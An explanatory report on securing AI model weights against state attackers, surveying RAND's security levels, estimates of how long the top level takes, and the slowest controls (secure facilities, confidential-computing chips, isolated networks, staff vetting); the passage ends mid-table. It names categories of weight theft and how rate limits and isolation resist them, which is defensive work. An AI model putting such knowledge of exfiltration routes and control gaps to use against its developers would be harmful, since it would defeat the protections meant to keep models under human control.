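# How Long It Takes to Secure AI Model Weights Against State Attackers, and What Past Security Programmes Suggest

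## What do the security levels for model weights require, and when does the clock start and stop?

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns during training. A large language model consists mostly of these numbers, up to trillions of them, in files that can reach terabytes. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without its developer's permission. Developers therefore protect weights against theft, and some now plan for the hardest case, theft by a foreign intelligence service. Defending against that requires special buildings and chips, vetted staff, and software, and some of it takes years to put in place. Models keep improving in the meantime, so a developer that starts late may have weights worth stealing well before it can protect them.

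### What a thief gains, and why weights are easier to guard than ideas

RAND, an American policy research organisation, explained in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that a thief would target the weights first because they hold the result of all the data, computing time and researchers' refinements that went into training. Estimates at the time put the training cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 at $78 million and that of Google's Gemini Ultra at nearly $200 million, while running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words). A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the plan for how the weights combine, but may be able to infer it from the weights file.

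Nobody can reliably take back a stolen copy. The theft leaves the original file unchanged, so the owner may never find out, as the trade publication SecurityWeek noted. If the owner does find out, the usual remedies, such as closing an account or withdrawing a model, work only on the owner's servers, and a thief who hands over one copy may have kept others. Thiergart (2025) added in *Security*, a talk on data centres and weights, that whoever holds the weights can remove the safety training the developer put in before release. By 2024 RAND counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, that had leaked irreversibly, citing a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

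However, the size of model weights greatly helps the defender. Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, imagines someone writing out a trillion-parameter model by hand at one number per second, which would take about 32,000 years. Copying over a cable is faster, but developers can limit the rate. If a server sent out no more than 400 kilobytes an hour, as in RAND's example, a one-terabyte file would take about 285 years to steal. A thief might shrink the file by storing each number less precisely or taking only part of the model, so RAND advises developers to assume that the useful part is at least ten times smaller. A file a tenth of the size would still take about 28 years to steal. This defence would fail if small models became dangerous enough to need protecting.

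Very few people need the weights file itself, since customers and most researchers need only the model's answers. But securing the weights doesn't protect the ideas used to build the model, because an engineer can remember a training technique and explain it to someone else in two sentences. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel on this problem, describes such know-how as spread across code, documents, conversations and memories, with no single place to secure. It can also be worth more than any one model, because a rival with enough chips and engineers can use it to build several future models.

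### How RAND built the scale

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts (31 according to the report's conclusion), including government security specialists, security staff and other senior people from leading AI companies, and two insider-threat specialists. From the interviews and the literature, they compiled 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories that range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, armed break-ins and intercepting stray electromagnetic signals. They included a method if it had worked in a real attack, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts said it had been used in secret cases.

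The experts then scored each method for five classes of attacker, which RAND calls operational capacities, OC1 to OC5. A score of 1 means at most a 20 percent chance that a single operation succeeds against an ordinary technology company, and a score of 5 means more than 80 percent. For example, planting a trained agent among a company's job applicants scored 1 for the three weakest classes, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. Each security level, SL1 to SL5, is meant to counter the attacker class with the same number and includes all the controls of the levels below it. RAND generally placed a countermeasure at the first level where the attack it addresses scored above 1, so defences against planted agents start at SL4.

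| Attacker class | Effort roughly equal to | Budget for the operation | Typical case | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited skills, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies; also disgruntled employees | SL3 |
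| OC4 | 100 specialists with state support, one year | Up to $10 million | Standard operations of leading intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the strongest states | SL5 |

The last two rows can describe the same country. The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful of OC5 operations, so whether a developer needs SL4 or SL5 depends largely on how badly some state wants its model. States can also do more than the budgets suggest, because a state that has already built its tools and its network of agents can reuse them at little extra cost.

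### Where the demands change in kind

SL1 and SL2 require good ordinary practice, such as prompt updates, hardware login keys, encrypted storage and outside penetration tests. SL3 is stricter but still recognisable as corporate security. Staff work with the weights only through software that makes copying hard, and no more than 20 people may make a full copy. Two people must approve changes to sensitive code, and the company screens employees for signs that they might steal. It also maintains two independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely. In May 2025, Thiergart guessed informally that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and getting to SL3.

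At SL4 the developer stops trusting software wherever a failure would expose the weights. RAND reasons that a leading intelligence agency has zero-days, flaws that the software's own maker does not yet know about, so it may already be able to defeat any protection that exists only as code. At SL3 software may enforce the rate limit on some of the routes to the weights, while at SL4 hardware must enforce it on every connection, for example with cables that cannot carry more. The weights are kept on machines physically separate from everything else, and all traffic passes through simple dedicated chips that cannot run arbitrary programs. RAND also asks for four independent layers of defence and for confidential computing, in which the processor itself shields the data it is working on. A developer may have to change the layout of its data centres to meet SL4, and RAND doubted that a standard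 cloud service could meet it.

SL5 requires training, and any research that touches the weights directly, to move to a network with no connection to outside systems. Nobody works alone there, and several people must approve any data that leaves. Specialists must prove mathematically that the critical hardware works as designed. The number of independent security layers rises to eight, and overall protection should match what the US government requires for its most sensitive intelligence. For models that must still serve customers, RAND proposed sealed devices that can run a model but cannot output its weights. No such device existed in 2024, and RAND wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible".

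Two years later, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) set out a first draft of a standard for the top level. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of AI developers, data-centre operators and security specialists. The draft requires a developer to isolate the whole network on which it builds, trains and internally uses its models. Within that network, the weights are kept in enclaves, each inside a single building, with a physical limit on outgoing data. Anything larger than the limit must be moved on encrypted disks, which may rule out training one model across several sites. The chips must protect a model even when an attacker controls the computer around them or has physical possession of them, which current commercial chips cannot do. The standard is mainly intended for a company that is close to automating its own AI research and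 earns more from using its best model internally than from serving it to customers. In 2025, Thiergart had listed as an open question whether a developer could still serve a model at SL5.

### Do the top levels work?

RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, differed over details of SL3, and disagreed on the fundamentals of SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 controls would be enough against every attacker, including the strongest states, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about whether a developer must cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, and whether rate limits are a cheap and powerful defence or a useless one that severely disrupts legitimate work.

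The scores count against the view that SL3 suffices. Eight of the 38 methods are probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but open to OC4 or OC5, and a defence designed to stop criminals would not need to address them. But the scores are only pooled opinions, which differed most about these stronger attackers. Most of the evidence that might settle the matter is secret. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, so anyone who judges by published cases will underrate the threat. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found a related split among the 20 experts they consulted about protecting ideas. Some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that shielded rooms and soundproofing were worth the money, while most from intelligence work considered them essential. Perhaps each group was generalising from the attacks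 it had seen.

Brundage calls the opposite camp "security doomers". They believe that developers cannot keep the strongest states out, or could do so only by slowing research so much that the effort defeats its purpose. He takes them seriously. Israel and the United States sabotaged Iran's uranium plant at Natanz despite heavy precautions, in an operation (Stuxnet) that reportedly cost about a billion dollars. But he argues that some very valuable things do stay safe while remaining usable, such as nuclear weapons and the small set of secret keys on which encrypted internet traffic depends. RAND had the same keys in mind when it proposed its sealed devices. The comparison is imperfect, because a key is tiny and rarely leaves its vault, whereas a popular model runs on thousands of chips all day. However, Brundage wants stealing weights to cost much more than training an equivalent model, not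 to be impossible, and this is a far lower standard than the doomers set. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, is more ambitious and proposes a national programme to reach the top level.

Any estimate of how long the work takes depends on which of these views is right. If SL3 is enough, most of the slow construction is unnecessary, but if nothing stops the strongest states, the work has no end point to measure to. RAND's definitions take a cautious middle position. They describe a system at SL1 to SL4 as one that "can likely thwart" its attackers, and a system at SL5 as one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of them.

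### Four dates

A sentence like "the upgrade took three years" means little until one knows which events it counts from and to. Four dates make different programmes comparable:

- **Threat recognised.** The people responsible for the system have a specific warning on record.
- **Measure decided.** Someone with authority over the budget or the rules commits to a particular protection.
- **First deployed.** The protection works in real use in at least one place. A laboratory trial does not count.
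- **Full coverage verified.** Someone has tested the protection everywhere it is needed, and it held.

Implementation lag is the time from the second date to the fourth. It excludes the years before the decision because those are spent persuading people, which better engineering cannot speed up. It continues past first deployment because partial protection does little to keep weights safe. RAND points out that a thief can avoid a well-secured server by taking a forgotten copy from a weaker one, and that strong defences against hacking do not make up for weak defences against bribery. A developer therefore reaches a level only when the slowest control is in place.

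Suppose a developer runs five data centres. In January 2027 its security team warns that spies could steal the weights over the network. The board argues about cost until January 2029, then orders hardware that caps outgoing data. The first data centre gets the hardware in January 2030 and the fifth in mid-2032, but testers discover a maintenance line that bypasses the cap, and the last site doesn't pass until January 2033. The company can truthfully say it went from decision to deployment in one year, and a critic can truthfully say it took six years to deal with a known threat. The implementation lag, from the decision to the last site passing, is four years. Stopping the clock at the last installation would leave out the final six months.

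The fourth date is the hardest to establish for weights because no outside body certifies the levels. RAND describes its lists of controls as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and it does not require government accreditation even at SL5. In the 2026 draft, the developer's own chief security officer or site manager accredits the secure facilities. A company could therefore reach its finishing date sooner by checking less. Better evidence would come from RAND's SL4 tests, in which a team starts inside the protected system and tries to get data out, and from its rule that if any one layer fails, the whole system counts as having failed.

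The second date can mislead too. The SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, wants developers to have the option, by 2028 or 2029, of switching to the top level "within six months of choosing to do so". The six months start at that final choice, when the shielded buildings, suitable chips and vetted staff should already be in place. A developer that wants the option has to commit money to those things years earlier, and the implementation lag starts with that commitment.

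## How long do experts say the highest security levels would take?

Expert estimates of the time needed to reach SL5 range from about one year to five. They differ partly because experts choose different start and end points. Some count until SL5 is in operation, while others count only until a developer could switch to it at short notice. Experts also make different assumptions about how much the US government would help.

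The five-year figure comes from the summary of RAND's 2024 report. Ladish (2024) repeated it in a conference talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. He was one of the first two people on Anthropic's security team, left in 2022, and went on to run Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies how people could misuse AI. At the low end, Dean (2025) allowed about twelve months in *Security Forecast*. That forecast is a supplement to *AI 2027*, a detailed story of how AI might develop up to the end of 2027, and it includes two polls of people at AI security workshops.

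Nevo's proposal for a national sprint, published in 2025 by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, falls in between. The SL5 Task Force has also announced two goals, one in Thiergart's May 2025 talk and one in the March 2026 draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues.

| Who and when | Target | Time given | Implied date | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladish, February 2024 | SL5 | Up to five years | Early 2029 | Takes the figure from RAND; expects heavy government involvement |
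| RAND, mid-2024 | Protection against the most capable attackers | "e.g., five years" | 2029 | From the start of work to deployment; help from national security agencies likely |
| Poll in Dean, November 2024 | SL5 across one developer's whole effort | 15 of 27 reject "less than 6 months" | None | Top US defence priority, budget above $100 billion |
| Poll in Dean, January 2025 | SL5 at one giant data-centre cluster | None | 41.5 percent chance before 2028 | None stated |
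| Dean, April 2025 | From SL3 to SL5, fully operating | About 12 months | December 2027 | Top-priority government effort after a theft |
| Thiergart, May 2025 | Option of SL5 | Within three years | May 2028 | Industry and government work together |
| Nevo, 2025 | Option of SL5 | Two to three years | 2027 to 2028 | National programme led from the White House; tools ready but perhaps not in use |
| Thiergart and colleagues, March 2026 | Option of SL5 | About two to four years | 2028 or 2029 | Slow items start at once; a further six months to switch on |

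No row covers the full time from a decision to verified coverage. RAND's five-year estimate ends at deployment, and three of the others end when a developer is ready to begin. Verification may also be slow. Ladish pointed out that a developer can't know it has reached SL5 until someone with a state's skills tries to break in. Private testers are less skilled, and they can't legally plant spies in the company or tamper with its suppliers.

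### Where the five years comes from

RAND wrote that developing and deploying the critical measures "may take significant time (e.g., five years)". It gave five years as an example and did not explain the number there. RAND's method did not include having the experts estimate how long the countermeasures would take. In its conclusion, RAND wrote only that some of the efforts might require years.

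RAND seems to have used the figure mainly to argue for an early start. It said developers should soon begin work on the physical limits on outgoing data, the sealed devices and the isolated networks. It normally advises a developer to finish one security level before spending heavily on the next, but says one that must climb several levels within a few years should start the slowest measures from the higher levels in parallel. Much of the other work is quicker, and RAND thought a developer that made security a priority could carry out most of its urgent recommendations within about a year. These include moving all copies of the weights onto a few monitored systems and cutting the number of people with access.

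Others soon repeated the five-year figure without the "e.g." SecurityWeek reported that the necessary measures could take five years to implement. Ladish gave a talk in February 2024, before RAND's final report came out, and relied on a ten-page interim version from 2023 and on conversations with two of the researchers. He first said that some of the research and development might take five years, but by the end of the talk he was giving five years as the time to reach SL5. He said that he didn't know enough to judge the number and would love someone to prove it wrong.

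So the three sources that appear to agree are one source. The five-year estimate could still be about right, because RAND's interviewees included six government security specialists and 14 senior people from leading AI companies, and some of them must have known how long secure facilities and new hardware take. But outsiders can't check the reasoning, so I would treat "five years" as "several years, and probably more than two".

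### Nevo's national sprint

Nevo led the RAND study, but his estimate of two to three years is for a different project and doesn't revise the study's estimate. He wants the US government to do or pay for much of the work. Like the Task Force, he aims only for the option of switching to SL5 quickly, which he calls optionality. His reason is that strict security slows developers down, while having the tools ready does not.

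He doubts that companies would get there alone. A company bears only part of the harm if a foreign state steals or sabotages its model, and if it spends heavily on security while its rivals do not, it falls behind. He therefore wants the National Security Council and the White House science office to coordinate a programme across the defence, energy and commerce departments and the intelligence agencies. It has five parts:

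- **Software.** The National Security Agency (NSA) would pass on its techniques for auditing code to AI companies, whose codebases can reach billions of lines. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would develop ways to rewrite insecure software and to prove mathematically that programs behave as intended, in a form that companies without specialists could use.
- **Hardware.** The government would share technology against tampering and stray signals, some of which it has so far kept to itself, and fund research on more secure chips. The Commerce Department would trace components from factory to data centre, including the shipping routes. The government might also stockpile critical parts, as it does with oil.
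- **Personnel.** Federal agencies would help companies to screen staff with sensitive access. This may require changes to employment law, for which Nevo cites the nuclear industry as a precedent.
- **Facilities.** After a feasibility study, the defence or energy department would build small pilot sites that run models but do not train them. Full-scale data centres would follow, owned by the government and run jointly with companies, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.
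- **Operations.** The NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems every quarter, using methods that commercial testers cannot. Intelligence agencies would also warn companies about threats and speed up clearances for key staff.

It is unclear how much of this would fit into two or three years. Nevo mentions that figure once, as the period over which the agencies would need to coordinate, and gives no dates for the individual parts. The feasibility study comes first, then the pilots, then the full-scale sites, and all three seem unlikely to be finished in that time. The goal for the hardware research is also modest. Nevo asks for at least level 5 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, at which components work in a realistic test setting but a chip is still some way from being in every server.

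It seems the sprint could produce tested designs, and perhaps a working pilot site, in two to three years. Nevo suggests the pilot could immediately help protect a model found to be dangerous only after training. It would not bring a whole company to SL5. The implied date of 2027 to 2028 depends on the US government having adopted the programme when he proposed it.

### Dean's twelve months and the workshop polls

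In Dean's scenario, China steals the leading American model in early 2027. The US government finds out within a month and steps in, and the company goes from SL3 to SL5 by December. China reaches SL5 a few months earlier because it has gathered its AI work in one zone and fears American cyberattacks, while American data centres are more scattered.

Dean based the twelve-month estimate on a January 2025 poll of ten people at a forecasting session. Dean asked them to suppose that the US government discovered China had stolen a model with a perfect score on a hacking test. They put the chance that the government would urgently raise security to SL5 within six months at 32.8 percent. This only loosely supports the estimate, because the answer depended on both whether the government would act and whether the engineers could finish in time. Someone who thought the work would take four months but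 expected the government to delay would also have given a low probability.

The same ten people gave a 41.5 percent chance that a single cluster, either Stargate (OpenAI's giant data-centre project) or one of similar size, would meet SL5 before 2028. Dean raised this estimate for his scenario, which assumes faster AI progress and a more active government than the participants were asked to assume.

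An earlier poll by Dean, of 27 people at a workshop in Berkeley in November 2024, gives a rough lower limit. It asked about a government that made AI security its top defence priority and had more than $100 billion to spend. Fifteen respondents rejected the claim that SL5 would then take less than six months, six accepted it and six were neutral. Seventeen also agreed that no company would succeed in reaching SL5 voluntarily, without legal pressure or incentives and government assistance. The groups polled were small and had chosen to attend AI security events, so they may worry more about theft than other security professionals do.

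Others in the field think it would take at least a couple of years in practice, because going faster would probably be prohibitively expensive. This is also an impression from conversations with security staff, and it isn't based on a cost estimate. Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget, but he said this number wasn't well calibrated either.

### Has the target date slipped?

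The SL5 Task Force is the only group here that has published more than one date. In May 2025, Thiergart said the task force wanted American developers to have the option of SL5 within three years (by May 2028). In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues gave the date as "2028/2029". If that means the end of 2028, the goal slipped by seven months in the ten months between the two statements. If it means the end of 2029, the goal slipped by 19 months, and a developer that then took six months to switch on SL5 would be operating at that level in mid-2030.

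Other statements from the group point to little or no slippage. Foresight Institute's 2026 profile, *Lisa Thiergart*, and her profile at MATS, a research training programme, both give the goal as 2028. The MATS profile adds that her team is building mock SL5 data centres with AI developers. The time allowed for switching on varies more. The Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank that houses the Task Force, promised three to six months in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* but one to three months in its staff profile, *Lisa Thiergart*. Both pages are undated, so it is unclear whether the promise has weakened.

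In the table, RAND's five years from 2024, the Task Force's three years from 2025 and its newer goal from 2026 all end in 2028 or 2029. The durations shrink, but the finishing date hardly moves. This could reflect steady progress, or people may have picked the date by which they wanted protection and counted backwards.

There is good evidence for the second explanation in the Task Force's case. Thiergart said in 2025 that the work needed to happen in one to two years, given that human-level AI might be less than two years away. The draft standard is mainly for companies close to automating AI research, and Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028. A deadline based on when advanced AI might arrive can be sensible, but it is weak evidence about how long the work takes.

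Thiergart's schedule also depends on skipping steps that government programmes normally include. She argued that there is no time to bring the supply chain back to the United States or to hire only American citizens, that government clearances are too slow, and that engineers won't move to the desert to work near a data centre. Other controls would have to make up for the missing steps. The 2026 draft leaves open whether vetting by private companies can be good enough against a top state. If it can't, some of the slow steps would be needed after all.

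The estimates also come from overlapping groups of experts. Every estimate in the table uses RAND's definition of the top level or an adapted version of it. Two of the rows come from Nevo. RAND and the Task Force both thank Jason Clinton of Anthropic and two former Google security chiefs, Vijay Bolina and Phil Venables, for their advice. Without repeats, the table contains perhaps four separate judgments. RAND's, Nevo's and Dean's are single totals with no breakdown into tasks.

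If RAND's five-year estimate is right, counting from the Task Force's founding in March 2025, the work would take until March 2030, which is later than the Task Force's target. A developer that first commits serious money in December 2026 would need until December 2031.

### Could the answer be never?

The sceptics whom Brundage calls "security doomers" consider all these dates irrelevant, because they believe the strongest states would get in however long the work took. Another objection is that RAND's list of controls leaves out some standard espionage techniques. The sceptics' view has some historical support. Ladish described how China obtained many of the designs for the American F-35 fighter by breaking into less secure contractors and moving from there into other companies, even though the US government had strong reasons to protect the project.

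The sceptics also argue that companies will refuse the controls that might work, such as complete isolation and strict limits on suppliers, because they are too disruptive, and will instead install something weaker and call it equivalent. This argument is harder to answer than the first, because every estimate in the table depends on somebody deciding to do the work properly. The Institute for Security and Technology itself thinks that on the default path SL5 will probably not arrive before AI can automate AI research.

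Brundage responded to the first argument that theft need only be very expensive, not impossible. Thiergart likewise thought that the field, though about three years late, could certainly make attacks much more expensive. Ladish agrees with the sceptics that advanced states can break into almost any target, but adds that they have to choose their targets carefully. Finding a new software flaw can cost millions of dollars, and each use risks revealing it to the defenders, who then fix it. High costs alone may not deter a state that wants one particular model badly enough, since it can afford a billion-dollar operation, but they would limit how many models it can go after, and how often.

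Time may be the better measure of security. Dean counts a developer as having reached a level if it has a 95 percent chance of stopping the matching attacker from stealing the weights in under two months. To steal the ten-terabyte model he expected in April 2027 in two months, a thief would have to move five terabytes a month. A developer that limited the outflow to one terabyte a month would stretch the theft to ten months. That would defeat a two-month attempt, but not necessarily the strongest attackers on RAND's scale, who can spend several years on one operation. Some of the disagreement about whether SL5 is possible is therefore about how long the defence has to hold.

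The value of delaying a theft depends on the model. If a thief needs two years to copy a model, it may be of little commercial use by then if the developer has built much better ones. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon will be just as dangerous two years later.

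## Which controls take longest, and why?

The slowest parts of an SL5 programme are probably the chips and the buildings. Chipmakers have to design the security features into the silicon, which takes years, and a large secure facility may take two to three years to build and approve. A US government clearance takes about eight months. There is much less evidence about how long it takes to move research onto an isolated network or check a supply chain.

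The draft SL5 standard of March 2026 is the most detailed guide to the work. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as additions to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls, and limited this first version to measures a developer must plan years ahead. Its 43 controls fall into ten families, and 14 of the controls cover buying equipment and checking suppliers. A developer would also need many other controls, including most of those in existing high-security government baselines. The draft identifies the slow items but rarely gives durations, so most of the figures below come from other fields.

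### Secure facilities

The US government keeps its most sensitive intelligence in SCIFs (sensitive compartmented information facilities), which can be as small as a shipping container or as large as a building. Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), issued in 2010, sets the rules for them. The draft standard applies a subset of these rules to every place from which someone could reach the protected network, including remote offices.

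Walls, floor and ceiling must form one continuous barrier that blocks sound and radio signals. Builders have to seal or filter every pipe, duct and cable that passes through it, because each is a possible gap. The power supply needs its own conditioning because an eavesdropper can learn something from fluctuations on the line. Windows and wireless devices are banned, and people enter through a vestibule with two interlocking doors. The draft also puts the machines that hold the weights in shielded racks, which cut stray signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power.

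DoD's *SCIF/SAPF Planning, Design, and Construction* (2023), the US military's building criteria, sets out the order of work. An official first approves the concept, and a planning team then decides how much protection the site needs. A security plan controls who may see the drawings and work on the site. Inspectors check the work during construction, and the builders photograph it. Accreditation, the formal confirmation that the facility meets the rules, starts during planning and must be complete before the facility can operate, according to NAVFAC (2022), the US Navy's engineering command. Adamo Security, a company that builds SCIFs, warns that anyone who starts construction before the official approves the project does so at their own risk, because the government may refuse to accredit the room even if it meets the standard.

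Adamo Security has rarely seen even the smallest project finish in under six months. For ordinary SCIFs, Area Development's *Navigating the new era of SCIF construction* (2025) gives 12 to 18 months for accreditation, though it doesn't make clear whether that includes construction. It adds that stricter rules on radio shielding, expected that year, could double this to 24 to 36 months. Plante Moran's *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026) puts the whole process, from building to accreditation, at up to "several years". These figures come from the trade press and from firms that build secure rooms or advise on them, and none is for a data centre full of AI chips. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon kicks off pursuit of mobile SCIFs to aid defense companies* reported that the Pentagon planned about 50 transportable SCIFs because small suppliers struggle with the time and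 money that a permanent one takes.

Apart from any security work, a new data centre needs electrical equipment, which can take so long to arrive that the building is finished before it has power. Jhaveri's *The AI data center bill of materials* put the wait at 45 to 80 weeks for switchgear and 80 to 210 weeks, or up to four years, for large power transformers.

A private company also needs a government sponsor to apply for accreditation, normally the agency that has given it a classified contract. Under the draft standard, developers would accredit themselves instead, but Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether that gives meaningful assurance. If it does not, developers will need sponsors, and those that have already built without an official's approval may have to rebuild. According to the draft, SL5 may also need an updated ICD 705 and extra rules for AI data centres.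 Until someone writes those rules, architects have to guess at part of the specification.

### Chips that protect the model from their own host

An AI chip sits inside an ordinary computer, the host, whose processor runs the operating system and sends the chip its work. In most systems, whoever controls the host can read what the chip is working on. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this, and the draft standard calls for a strict form of it. Data must be encrypted on its way into and out of the chip, and readable only inside it. The chip must block the host's access to its memory, encrypt its traffic with neighbouring chips and run only code that carries a valid signature. It must also be able to prove its identity with a key built in at the factory, and resist someone who physically opens it.

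NVIDIA's Blackwell chips offered part of this when the draft came out in March 2026. Thiergart and colleagues describe three gaps:

- The chip's memory isolation and code checks depend on a protected area of the host's main processor. If that protection fails, the AI chip's may fail with it.
- Commercial suppliers exclude physical attacks from what they promise to resist. A state that can plant an employee or intercept a delivery may well get its hands on a chip.
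- Existing chips can check that each operation is permitted, but they have no way to stop an attacker from combining permitted operations to leak data.

Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, addresses the first gap by not requiring the main processor to be trustworthy. The chip's built-in software also checks that tasks run in an approved order, which would help with the third gap. Another approach is to let the chip run only large, fixed blocks of code that someone has verified cannot leak data, alone or together. This would not require the chipmaker's help, but it would complicate the developer's software. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether either method can handle ordinary training and research, and whether suitable chips will be available in time.

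To get the missing features, a developer has to tell the chipmaker what it needs before the chip's basic architecture is settled. The chipmaker then completes the design and sends it to the factory, a step called tapeout, after which nobody can add a hardware feature. A request that arrives too late has to wait for the next generation. Once the chips are made, the developer tests a sample before accepting the order, for example by trying to read protected memory from the host and to load unsigned software.

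The draft says only that hardware security features take "years" to develop. Delivery is a small part of the wait, since Jhaveri put lead times for leading AI chips at about 8 to 16 weeks. Hardware security is probably the hardest item on the list for a single developer to speed up. Chipmakers design for all their customers, most of whom presumably don't expect to be attacked by a foreign intelligence service, and extra protection may slow the chip or take up space on it.

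### Moving research onto an isolated network

Isolating a network is slow because several thousand people and programs have to change how they work once it is disconnected. Physically disconnecting it is quick in principle.

A developer first has to sort its work by whether it needs the weights. Training a model, running it and studying its internals all require them, so this work moves into the enclaves, where nobody may write code interactively. A researcher who can now change a line and rerun an experiment within seconds would have to write the code outside the enclave, have it tested and signed, and then send it in. The wider isolated network has looser rules so that people and AI models can still experiment, but untested code there must run in confined environments.

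The next job is to control what enters and leaves the enclave. Training data, code and prompts from outside go to a physically separate staging area, where software screens them for material designed to corrupt or trick a model. People review whatever the software flags. Outgoing data must stay within the physical limit on the enclave's connection, so the developer may need to redesign its tools to send less, for instance by removing a model's intermediate reasoning before sending an answer.

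Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how long it takes developers to move to a radically simpler set of training software. In 2025, Thiergart asked how they could do this "in one to two years", but this was a goal, not an estimate. Two parts of the job can't be scheduled, because they depend on unsolved problems.

Screening data for malicious content is one of the controls that take longest. Thiergart and colleagues write that the best available defences against malicious data are insufficient against sophisticated attackers, and they are uncertain whether the necessary breakthroughs will come. A developer can therefore build the staging area on time and still be unable to trust the data that passes through it.

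The other is the link between sites. The draft requires at least two encryption devices in a row at each end, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. It leaves open whether even several such devices would keep out a state attacker over a long distance. For now, it forbids direct network links between enclaves, which leaves only the encrypted disks for large transfers. Data centres that train one model together normally exchange updates continually. As a speculative example, the draft suggests training in which the sites swap updates by disk once a day. If nothing like this works, the developer needs one site large enough for the whole training run, and the schedule depends even more on the building and its power supply.

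RAND noted in 2024 that developers are also limited in how far they can isolate a commercial model, because most customers expect it to be online at all times. A company that sells access may therefore have to keep a connected system running for customers while it builds a separate one for its most valuable models.

### Vetting staff

The draft standard assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels, based on how close the job is to the weights and the systems that protect them. All staff fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances. For the top two levels, investigators also interview the employee and people who know them. Staff then sign access agreements, and monitoring and repeat checks continue for as long as they hold the job.

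The nearest comparison for durations is a US Top Secret clearance. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, reported in 2026 that the process took an average of 243 days for defence contractors' staff. Starting the case took 20 days and the investigation took 97. More than half the time, 126 days, went to adjudication, in which an official weighs the findings and decides whether to grant the clearance.

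Older figures look shorter because they leave out the slowest tenth of cases. The fastest 90 percent of new Top Secret clearances took an average of 206 days in early 2025, against a goal of 114, according to *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), testimony from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees federal vetting reform, put the figure at 205 days at the end of that year in its *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review (FY26-Q2)* (2026). All these numbers are uncertain. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) found that more than 60 percent of the clearance data it reviewed was inaccurate or incomplete.

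The delay comes mostly from queues and old computer systems. The Defense Department began building a new system for background checks in 2016 and expected to finish in 2019, but its current target is the end of September 2027. Reform can speed up parts of the process. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) shows that the time to investigate people for the most sensitive jobs fell from 157 days to 60. But the number of pending cases then rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the middle of the year. Across all federal vetting, about 80 percent of people can start work on a preliminary decision, before the full check is complete. The draft standard also allows provisional access, with compensating controls. Early access is a real risk when a state plants agents among job applicants, since the unfinished part of the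 check may be the part that would have caught them.

A developer that vets its own staff avoids the wait for government clearances and might finish sooner, but it can use only records that private companies may lawfully see, which exclude intelligence files. Thiergart and colleagues also report no agreed way to screen foreign staff to an equal standard. This matters a great deal to AI companies because many of their engineers are not US citizens. Some American states, including California and Illinois, also have laws that may restrict staff monitoring. If private vetting proves too weak, the alternatives are classified contracts, information sharing with the government or new legislation, and a new law could easily take longer than the clearances.

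A developer with few staff vetted to the highest level would also have trouble installing or repairing thousands of machines quickly. Only those staff may enter the secure zones unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including a supplier's technician, needs a continuous escort.

### Supply chains and final tests

Checking the supply chain starts with a list of all direct suppliers, what they provide and how much damage a compromised part could do. The developer assesses each supplier and writes security requirements into the contracts. Suppliers must pass the same terms on to their subcontractors, and the developer is supposed to check suppliers several tiers further up. When critical parts arrive, inspectors X-ray them, analyse the materials and run electrical tests to find counterfeits or tampering. If no supplier is trustworthy enough, the developer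 may have to design the part itself.

The draft gives no duration for its 14 controls on buying and suppliers, and for ten of them it mostly refers to existing federal guidance. Negotiating with many companies is slow, particularly when the customer has no other supplier to turn to. The draft's provision for alternative suppliers "where feasible" may have little effect for leading AI chips. Private companies also can't use the Pentagon's programme of trusted chip factories without a government contract. Most of the supplier work can go on while the chips are in development, but inspecting parts has to wait until they are made.

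Final testing includes an attack on the whole system, so it has to wait until everything else is in place. Inspectors can approve a room and engineers can test a sample chip earlier. The draft calls for tests in which people try to get data out, but does not set their frequency or length. The worst result would be a flaw in the silicon that software cannot fix, because the developer would then have to wait for another chip.

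### A worked example

Project planners use the critical path, the longest chain of tasks that must be done in order, to find the shortest time a programme can take. The figures below are illustrative. The calculation uses only the middle column, and the last column shows the nearest published figure.

| Task | Assumed months | Nearest published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Secure facility | 30 | 24 to 36 months to accredit a SCIF under stricter rules, a forecast by Area Development |
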